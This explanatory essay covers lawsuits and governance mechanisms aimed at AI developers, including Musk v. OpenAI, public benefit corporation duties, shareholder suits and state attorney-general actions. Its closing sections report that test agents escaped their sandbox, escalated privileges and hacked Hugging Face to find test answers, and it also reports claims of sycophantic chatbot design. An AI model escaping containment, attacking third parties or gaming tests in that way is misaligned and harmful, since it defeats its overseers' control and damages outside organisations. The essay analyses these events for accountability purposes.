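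The evidence on what caused the epidemic is better, and some of it comes from the lawsuits. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert et al., 2022) uses court documents in which Purdue identified triplicate prescription rules as an obstacle to selling OxyContin. A few states had these rules, which required doctors to write certain prescriptions on three-part forms and send one copy to the state. The documents suggest that Purdue marketed less in those states. OxyContin distribution was more than 50% lower there in the years after the launch, and overdose deaths grew much more slowly for at least twenty years. Discovery revealed why the rules mattered, but a simple regulation that already existed in 1996 probably prevented more deaths than the later litigation did.

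### What AI has in common with tobacco and opioids

The tobacco and opioid plaintiffs could prove harm statistically. Smokers get lung cancer at 15 to 30 times the rate of nonsmokers, and a federal database tracked the shipment of 76 billion opioid pills between 2006 and 2012. AI developers hold records of their users' conversations, which could support large studies of chatbots and mental health, but the evidence in court so far is mainly individual cases. Even a higher suicide rate among heavy users would not by itself show that chatbots cause suicide, because people in distress may use chatbots more. Plaintiffs can trace the cause of an event like the attack on Hugging Face through computer logs, without statistics, but they have neither kind of evidence for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

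AI cases have started much sooner than tobacco and opioid cases did. Mississippi sued tobacco companies 44 years after the first major cancer studies, and the main wave of opioid cases came 21 years after the launch of OxyContin. Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Some of the tobacco delay occurred because lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, while a suicide or a cyberattack is visible at once. The comparison is less encouraging once a suit begins, because AI models change much faster than cigarettes did.

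AI differs most from tobacco and opioids in that no state can yet show comparable losses. Mississippi could point to years of smokers' medical bills, and counties could point to what opioids cost them in ambulances, jails and foster care. The lack of such bills is one reason the current AI suits are mostly about deception and ask for penalties and court orders. Those penalties are unlikely to frighten a large developer as much as a claim for decades of Medicaid spending frightened Philip Morris. States could claim larger losses if AI-assisted attacks damaged public hospitals or a state's own computer systems.

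Hidden documents are probably the closest parallel between those cases and AI. AI developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and their staff write much of it down. But cigarette companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, while some AI developers warn publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. A plaintiff would find it hard to prove that Anthropic concealed the general danger after the company disclosed it in a registration statement. It is easier to look for a specific gap between what a company told the public about its testing and what its employees knew, which is what California alleges against OpenAI.

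The largest developers could pay a tobacco-sized settlement in yearly installments, as the cigarette companies did, and smaller ones might go bankrupt, as Purdue did. But if the installments depended on sales of AI services, states would lose money whenever a court took a dangerous model off the market. The Illinois bond dispute suggests that some states would then side with the developer.

Tobacco litigation could also do some good even if it came late, because a smoker who quits in middle age avoids much of the risk. The harm from opioids was harder to undo. After Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010, heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. A developer can fix a harmful chatbot for every user at once, which is far quicker than getting a country to stop smoking. But it can't recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights (the numbers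 that make the model work), and no settlement would reverse a catastrophe.

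## Can founders and shareholders hold a developer to its mission?

Mississippi could sue the cigarette companies because it had paid smokers' medical bills. When an AI developer abandons its mission, it may not cost anyone money, so a plaintiff needs some other connection to the mission. Founders and shareholders have one because they put money into an organization with a stated purpose. But a founder may have become a competitor by the time he sues, and shareholders may profit from the change.

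### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and gave it $38 million in its first years. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, after Musk had left, and took a $10 billion investment from Microsoft in 2023. Musk sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on August 5.

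The main claim at trial was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given the money to a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for everyone, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business for private gain. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning they had unfairly kept a benefit. Brockman revealed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he couldn't control the company.

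Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the nonprofit still owns about a quarter of the business, a stake worth over $200 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. But the nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and wealth alone doesn't achieve that.

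Musk had tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring, but in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused him a preliminary injunction, which would have kept things as they were until trial. She thought it was a toss-up whether the founders' early communications and Musk's donations had created a trust that a court could enforce, and a plaintiff normally needs better odds than that. She accepted that using the public's money to convert a charity causes irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, seven months before the verdict, so a later ruling for Musk would have meant undoing the restructuring of a company that already had new shareholders.

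Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman to leave the board. His expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. (*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* [Goldman, 2026] used the higher figure common in the press.) Winning all of this would have changed who held the money and who ran the company, but it would not have required OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

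The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The nine jurors only advised Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision. On May 18, 2026, they took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge, who had already started hearing evidence about remedies, accepted the verdict and dismissed the case.

### Why August 2021 was the dividing date

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, his main claim, and two for unjust enrichment, according to The AI Report's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI on Statute of Limitations*. Each period starts when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong. Musk filed the suit on August 5, 2024, so his main claim was too late if he should have known of the breach before August 5, 2021. For unjust enrichment, the cutoff was August 5, 2022. His first suit didn't extend these deadlines, because a case the plaintiff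 withdraws generally doesn't pause the time limit.

OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove the caps on its investors' profits. The judge twice refused to decide this dispute before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

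If a developer moves away from its mission in small steps, a donor's lawsuit may always come too early or too late. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have said that it hadn't broken any promise, because the nonprofit was still in control and investors' profits were capped. By the time OpenAI removed the caps, Musk had known about the for-profit for years.

The deadline still has a reasonable purpose, since employees and investors spent years building on the new structure while Musk waited. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" for this reason and said Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor.

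The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, so they didn't decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. They also didn't rule on the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

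Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*). Appeals there often take a year or more, so a decision may not come before the second half of 2027. Appellate judges rarely overturn findings of fact, so his best chance is to show that the trial court misunderstood the law on when the time limit for suing begins. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* expects the appeal to be limited to a narrow question of that kind. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get only another trial.

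### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

Under the traditional American rule, the state attorney general enforces a charity's purpose and the donor doesn't, because the donor has given the money away and the public is supposed to benefit from it. The rule also protects charities from donors who want to keep managing their gifts. In *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had paid for scholarships that went to nursing students, and the university then closed its nursing school. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled that the foundation couldn't sue because it hadn't reserved that right when it made the gift.

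There are several exceptions, which vary by state:

- A donor can write a right to sue into the gift agreement.
- In many states, a person who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it.
- A charity's current directors or trustees can sue their colleagues for misusing its property.
- An attorney general can authorize a private person to sue in the state's name.

Some courts have been more willing to let donors sue. R. Brinkley Smithers had promised a New York hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center, and the hospital later decided to sell the center's building. The state attorney general negotiated a settlement, but Smithers's widow thought it too lenient. In 2001 a New York appeals court let her sue on behalf of his estate. Her case is a good argument for donor suits, because a donor's family may care more about one gift than an official responsible for every charity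 in the state does.

Musk benefited from the same trend. OpenAI argued that he lacked standing because he had donated through intermediaries, which legally owned the money once he had handed it over. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument, partly because it would have left far fewer people able to enforce charitable trusts. (California's attorney general had declined to join the suit.)

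Her ruling helps future donors, although it doesn't bind other judges. The appeal puts it at risk because OpenAI can defend its victory on other grounds, including that Musk lacked standing to sue. Musk warned that the verdict could set a bad precedent for charities and their donors, but a Ninth Circuit decision that he had no right to sue would set a worse one.

### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

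Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must balance profit, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Most people can't sue over the balancing duty, because Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

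At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% of OpenAI costs about $17 billion. Once OpenAI lists its shares, the stake needed to sue will fall to $2 million. In this respect a stock market listing makes a company's mission easier to enforce, although people usually expect a listing to weaken it. An advocacy group could raise $2 million and buy Anthropic shares today. It would have to buy them before the decision it wanted to challenge, because a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong.

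Winning would be much harder than getting into court. Under section 365, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a worrying safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably meet that standard. Directors normally don't owe damages for balancing badly, so the most a plaintiff could realistically expect is a court order.

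There is also very little precedent. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, notes that the few listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI developers. The experts she interviewed said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Delaware requires a PBC to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but lets it choose the measures.

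While OpenAI remains private, only a few large investors can meet the 2% threshold. The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious candidate to enforce the mission, which was originally its own, but when the restructuring closed in October 2025, its board and the company's had nearly the same members. A suit by the foundation would have put those people on both sides. Microsoft also owns enough shares, but Musk accused it of helping to violate the mission.

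### Guardians who vote instead of suing

Anthropic relies mainly on votes to protect its mission. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in the company, vote a special share that helps choose the board. According to the registration statement, the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority is thin by Ortutay's account, because the trust elects only three of the seven directors outright. The other stockholders elect three more, and the founders control 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to the appointment or removal. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

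The trustees probably can't sue over the balancing duty either. Their single share has no economic rights and they can't sell it, so it could hardly count as $2 million of stock. They can replace the directors they elect, but if the founders kept control of the other four seats, those directors could outvote the trustees' directors on a dangerous release and leave the trustees with no case to bring. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the company and long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, which would help if the trustees broke their own rules but not if they followed them and lost the vote.

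Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare this arrangement to Ben & Jerry's. Only three companies have ever given such guardians power to override investors, according to Fortune (2026), and one of those attempts failed badly. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 that board sued to stop Unilever from selling the Israeli business. A federal judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had silenced it. Unlike most mission guardians, the board had a contract it could enforce in court, but Unilever still owned the company and controlled its money.

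### Suing directors who ignored a danger

Stockholders of any corporation can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. If they win, the money goes to the company. Before suing, they must ask the board to bring the case itself, or explain in detail why too many of the directors couldn't decide fairly.

The main claim for failed oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a health care company. The plaintiff must show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness isn't enough, because the directors must have acted in bad faith.

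For years almost every such claim failed. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, the company's central risk. Boeing's stockholders made a similar argument about aircraft safety after two crashes of the 737 MAX, and in 2021 they settled for $237.5 million.

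Model safety looks at least as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But large developers already have safety committees and frameworks, so a plaintiff would usually have to prove that directors knowingly ignored a warning. Delaware judges also distinguish breaking the law from taking a business risk. In 2022 one dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The board had handled cybersecurity poorly, but the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it knowingly let the company break the law.

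California's SB 53 makes this distinction less of an obstacle because it legally binds large developers to their safety frameworks. A board that knowingly let managers ignore the framework would be letting them break the law. A derivative suit could seek whatever the breach cost the company, including lost business and legal bills, which might be far more than SB 53's capped penalties. Stockholders could then enforce the law indirectly, without waiting for the attorney general.

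Derivative suits have already changed how some AI developers operate, though mostly over older problems such as antitrust and privacy. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance to settle a suit over its antitrust violations. Meta's stockholders accused its directors of letting the company break a federal privacy order, and the parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial. Tesla's stockholders sued Musk in 2024 for starting xAI and allegedly moving staff and scarce computer chips to it from Tesla. They had a strong financial reason to object, because the alleged diversion would hurt their own company. Stockholders have less financial reason to object when a developer skips a safety test, because that usually saves them money, at least until something goes wrong.

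### Suing over misleading statements about safety

False claims about safety can be expensive for a company under securities fraud law, which protects investors from deception but doesn't require companies to be safe. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people. Investors sued because Massey had told them that safety came first and had published misleadingly low injury rates. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

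An investor who sues under the main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, has to prove several things:

- **A false or misleading statement.** Courts usually dismiss claims about vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously". A statement that the company tested a particular model for a particular danger is specific enough to be false.
- **Importance.** The truth would have mattered to a reasonable investor.
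- **Intent or recklessness.** The complaint must contain facts that make deception at least as plausible as an innocent explanation.
- **Reliance and loss.** The investor relied on the statement or on a market price that reflected it, and lost money because it was false, usually when the truth came out and the price fell.

The investor normally has to meet the third requirement before discovery, so leaks and former employees matter a great deal. The fourth limits what the claim can do for safety, because if a developer lies about testing a model and nothing goes wrong, the share price may never fall, leaving investors with no loss to recover.

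People who buy shares under a false registration statement have an easier claim, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for important false statements in that document even if nobody meant to deceive. Anthropic's specific descriptions of its safety practices therefore carry more legal risk in its registration statement than they did in its blog posts.

That may explain why the document has so many warnings. Its risk disclosures run to more than 90 pages and include "existential risks to humanity" and the difficulty of replacing directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Such warnings protect a company only if they don't misrepresent what has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet for describing security failures as a possibility when it had already found one in its Google+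 social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that warned investors its agents might escape a test environment, when it knew some already had, could face the same argument.

Investors have often sued companies for exaggerating their AI products. Apple's shareholders, for example, sued in 2025 over its statements about when a more capable Siri would be ready. Such suits can make companies more careful about what they promise, but they rarely concern danger to anyone outside the company.

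### SpaceX's limits on shareholder suits

SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, shows how far a company can restrict these claims. It is a Texas corporation, not a PBC, and xAI dropped its own status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024. SpaceX's bylaws require a stockholder to own at least 3% of the shares to bring a derivative suit, which Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* calculated as about $37 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. At the valuation in the share offering, it was about $53 billion, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. A group of pension officials thought that probably only Musk owned enough shares to sue, and he would normally be the person such a suit targeted.

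Texas made this possible in 2025 with Senate Bill 29, which lets companies set ownership thresholds of up to 3%, according to The Texas Lawbook. State law also protects directors and officers from liability except for fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's powers or knowing violations of law.

The bylaws also require disputes to go to the Texas Business Court or private arbitration, with other Texas courts as a fallback. They ban class actions in all these venues and waive the right to a jury, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Until recently, a company couldn't have listed its shares with an arbitration clause like this. In September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said it would no longer block a registration statement over such a clause (Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before*).

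The ban on class actions probably matters more than the arbitration. If a false statement about safety cost 100,000 investors $10,000 each, they would have lost $1 billion, but hardly any of them could afford to sue alone. The SEC could bring its own case, but SEC enforcement returned only $345 million to investors in 2024, compared with $3.7 billion from class actions, according to Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. Labaton is a law firm that represents investors, so it has an interest in the comparison. Critics of class actions reply that the company pays most settlements, so current shareholders are largely compensating former ones.

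Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and a 2025 change to Delaware law appears to rule out SpaceX's approach by requiring that stockholders be able to bring such claims in at least one Delaware court. OpenAI's terms aren't public yet. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026), and has since postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

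| Developer | Must directors balance profit with a public benefit? | Stake needed to sue | Class actions by investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Delaware, listed) | Yes | $2 million, for a suit over the balancing duty | Delaware law appears to protect access to court |
| OpenAI Group (Delaware, private) | Yes | 2%, or about $17 billion, for the same kind of suit | Terms not yet public |
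| SpaceX (Texas, listed) | No | 3%, or about $53 billion at listing, for a derivative suit | Bylaws ban them |

### Who is left to sue

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can say no when profit and mission conflict. OpenAI's directors tried in November 2023, when they fired Altman for not being consistently candid with them. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and both groups had a great deal of money at stake in the company's success. Altman returned within days, and directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

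Toner and McCauley might have been better plaintiffs than Musk. They weren't running a competitor, and they knew of the alleged problems while they were still directors. Three months before they fired Altman, California's Supreme Court had ruled in *Turner v. Victoria* that charity directors who sue and then lose their seats can continue the case. But Toner and McCauley had to sue while they were still on the board, which gave them only a few days after the firing, and few directors would have a lawsuit ready that soon.

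Among shareholders, pension funds have the best reason to care about a developer's mission. A large fund owns a small part of almost every listed company, so it could lose more from an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy than it gained from one developer's profits. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made a similar argument in a Delaware lawsuit, saying that Meta's directors should consider the harm their decisions did to its shareholders' other investments. The court dismissed his case in 2024 because directors of an ordinary corporation owe duties to shareholders only as owners of that company.

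A PBC's directors have to consider the interests of people other than shareholders, so McRitchie's argument should be stronger against Anthropic. A pension fund could easily buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares, and officials who oversee public pensions in New York and California have already objected to SpaceX's restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). But few funds would probably sue to make a profitable company more cautious. They would have to pay for a case they would probably lose, and winning might lower the value of their own shares.

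That leaves the attorneys general, who can sue without owning shares or having donated. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, compared with Musk's three, so a claim about the for-profit that OpenAI created in 2019 might not expire until 2029. But in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the plan.

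## Can state attorneys general enforce safety and mission promises?

The two attorneys general could set conditions because a charity controlled OpenAI's business. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. Because OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, Attorney General Kathy Jennings was acting for "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

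Attorneys general also enforce consumer protection law, which covers almost any business that deals with a state's residents, including all the largest AI developers. They cannot use charity law against Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, because OpenAI is the only one of these developers with a nonprofit parent. But consumer protection law mainly governs how companies treat the public and what they tell it.

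### The October 2025 conditions

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing the plan in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and coordinated with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI dropped that plan and proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control. Jennings's office gives the two attorneys general much of the credit, and OpenAI mentioned its discussions with them when it announced the change. Neither had sued, and no court ruling has yet changed OpenAI's structure as much as this review did.

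Both attorneys general then agreed not to object to the new plan if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains Bonta's conditions, and Jennings's are very similar.

The first important condition is that the OpenAI Foundation keeps control. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of shares, and the company needs the foundation's written approval to issue more of them. If the company refused to accept a director's removal, the foundation could sue in Delaware and would probably win quickly. But the foundation's board may give up the shares. An attorney general who objected would have to prove that the board had breached its duty to the charity, which is harder than enforcing a removal.

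The second condition is that the company's certificate of incorporation must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who only have to balance the two. A plaintiff could use board minutes or emails to show that directors had delayed a safety measure to protect revenue.

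However, this condition limits only the reasons directors may act on, so directors who sincerely think that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model early can release it despite the danger. Directors could also argue that revenue serves the mission because research is expensive. A judge would find it hard to tell whether they believed that or just wanted to make money.

The third condition protects the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. OpenAI also had to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. If the company released a model the committee had blocked, it would breach that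 contract, and an attorney general would have an unusually simple case.

The committee is more likely to block too little. That would not break the condition, because the committee can halt a release but has no duty to. It also oversees model development, which includes the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the halting power spelled out in the conditions applies to releases, and those agents escaped during a test.

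The fourth condition is notice. The foundation must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant reduction in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Jennings is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither attorney general gets a veto, but three weeks is long enough to ask a judge for a temporary order, and stopping a transaction is much easier than reversing it after investors have paid. A failure to give notice would also be the easiest breach to prove, because it depends mostly on dates.

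### What happens if OpenAI breaks a condition

The California memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta would most likely ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and nobody else can enforce it.

Bonta has a second source of leverage. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the understanding that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could revive his objection if it hadn't. But a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring now, and even more reluctant once OpenAI lists its shares.

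Delaware's attorney general has an even stronger power on paper, which is to ask the state's Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. Revocation is so extreme for a company of OpenAI's size that it is hardly a credible threat.

Many of the conditions also work by giving the foundation rights, so its board is the natural first enforcer. The main objection to this arrangement is that the foundation's board overlaps with the company's. A director who had approved a risky release for the company would have to overrule it for the foundation.

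The attorneys general evidently saw the problem. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and at least one foundation director besides Kolter had to be off the company's board within a year, by late October 2026. Two directors outside the company's board can ask awkward questions, but they can't outvote the rest. The advantage of shared directors is that they know what the company is doing, while a fully separate board would depend on what the company chose to tell it. Kolter's right to attend the company board's meetings and receive its information is a better solution, because it gives him that knowledge without the conflict of interest.

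If the foundation's board won't act, an attorney general has to notice the breach himself. Bonta's office can meet members of a foundation committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission. Outside groups watch for breaches too. After Elon Musk lost his case in May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta asking his office to act, according to ArcaMax.

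### The suits over ChatGPT

Florida filed the first state suit on June 1, 2026, with ten counts that include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It named five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally, and it asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. Suing Altman himself could have a larger effect than the penalties, since a company can treat a penalty as a cost of doing business. (Companies usually pay their executives' legal bills, though, which weakens this effect.)

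Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They seek product changes, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Law360 reported that Texas, which also sued in October, alleges that ChatGPT is addictive to children. Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion.

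A family suing over a death has to show that ChatGPT caused it, while a state suing for deception mainly has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. The deaths and delusions described in the complaints are still important evidence that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI had suggested.

The eight attorneys general chose separate suits over one joint case. Iowa's Brenna Bird said that separate suits let each state use its own consumer fraud law, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what Nebraskans had suffered (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). OpenAI also can't end all the separate cases with one early win. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills introduced had not received even a committee vote.

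### How the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, since the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of the escape. The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service, then gained higher privileges and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems using stolen login credentials and other methods. OpenAI had told them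 to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on July 16, having recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The damage was small compared with what such agents might do. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the models had accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

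Attorneys general reacted within weeks. On August 4 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others wrote to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment was isolated. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that 15 attorneys general from Republican-leaning states told the company to keep its documents and halt certain high-risk tests. They couldn't order a halt by letter, but the demand to keep documents was more useful because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. Alabama announced an investigative subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

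Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, four months after the attack.

### California's case step by step

In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent a breakout. He adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to call the attack unforeseeable.

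Bonta then alleges that the reality was different. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI either ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, but does not say which. If OpenAI's staff ignored the signs, its assurances were probably dishonest, but even if they missed them, the assurances could have been misleading because the company had claimed constant oversight.

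He also alleges that the attack was one of many. Since July, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. The company has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. The total does not show how many of the incidents harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

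On these facts, Bonta makes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), he alleges that OpenAI misled the public and ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. The state doesn't have to show that any particular person believed the assurances or lost money. OpenAI could reply that few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased models. It could also argue that some of the assurances were too vague to mislead anyone, although the assurance of constant monitoring is fairly specific.

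The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on what OpenAI said, so it could work against a developer that had promised nothing. Bonta argues that escaped agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). A judge may doubt that an attack on one private company interfered with a public right, and courts in several states refused to extend nuisance law to opioids. The repeated incidents help Bonta because they suggest a continuing danger, but OpenAI will probably say it has fixed the problem.

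OpenAI has admitted the attack, so whether it happened is unlikely to be the main factual dispute. Turning off the filters is easy to defend, because a developer can't measure a model's hacking ability while filters are blocking it. The harder questions for OpenAI are whether it had good reason to trust the environment where it tested these models, and whether anyone was monitoring the tests.

### What the court could order

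Bonta wants court orders that make OpenAI stop the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. He also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Profits from unsafe testing would be hard to identify because OpenAI sells the finished models, not the tests.

The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, but up to $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading statement. California courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each misleading item as a violation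 and set the penalty at $1,250 each. A deception theory therefore gives Bonta much more financial leverage than a theory based only on the incidents.

An injunction would probably do more for safety than the penalties would. In August OpenAI said that it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It can now weaken those measures at will, but if a judge ordered it to keep them, it would need the court's permission to do so. Intentionally violating a UCL injunction can cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. One continuing violation would therefore cost at most about $2.2 million a year, far less than the $40 million precaution in the earlier example, so the threat of contempt of court would have to be the main deterrent.

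One defendant is the OpenAI Foundation, whose charitable assets Bonta is supposed to protect. He probably named it because it controls the company and has a committee that oversees safety. But any penalty the foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity, so he has reason to seek money mainly from the company and court orders against both.
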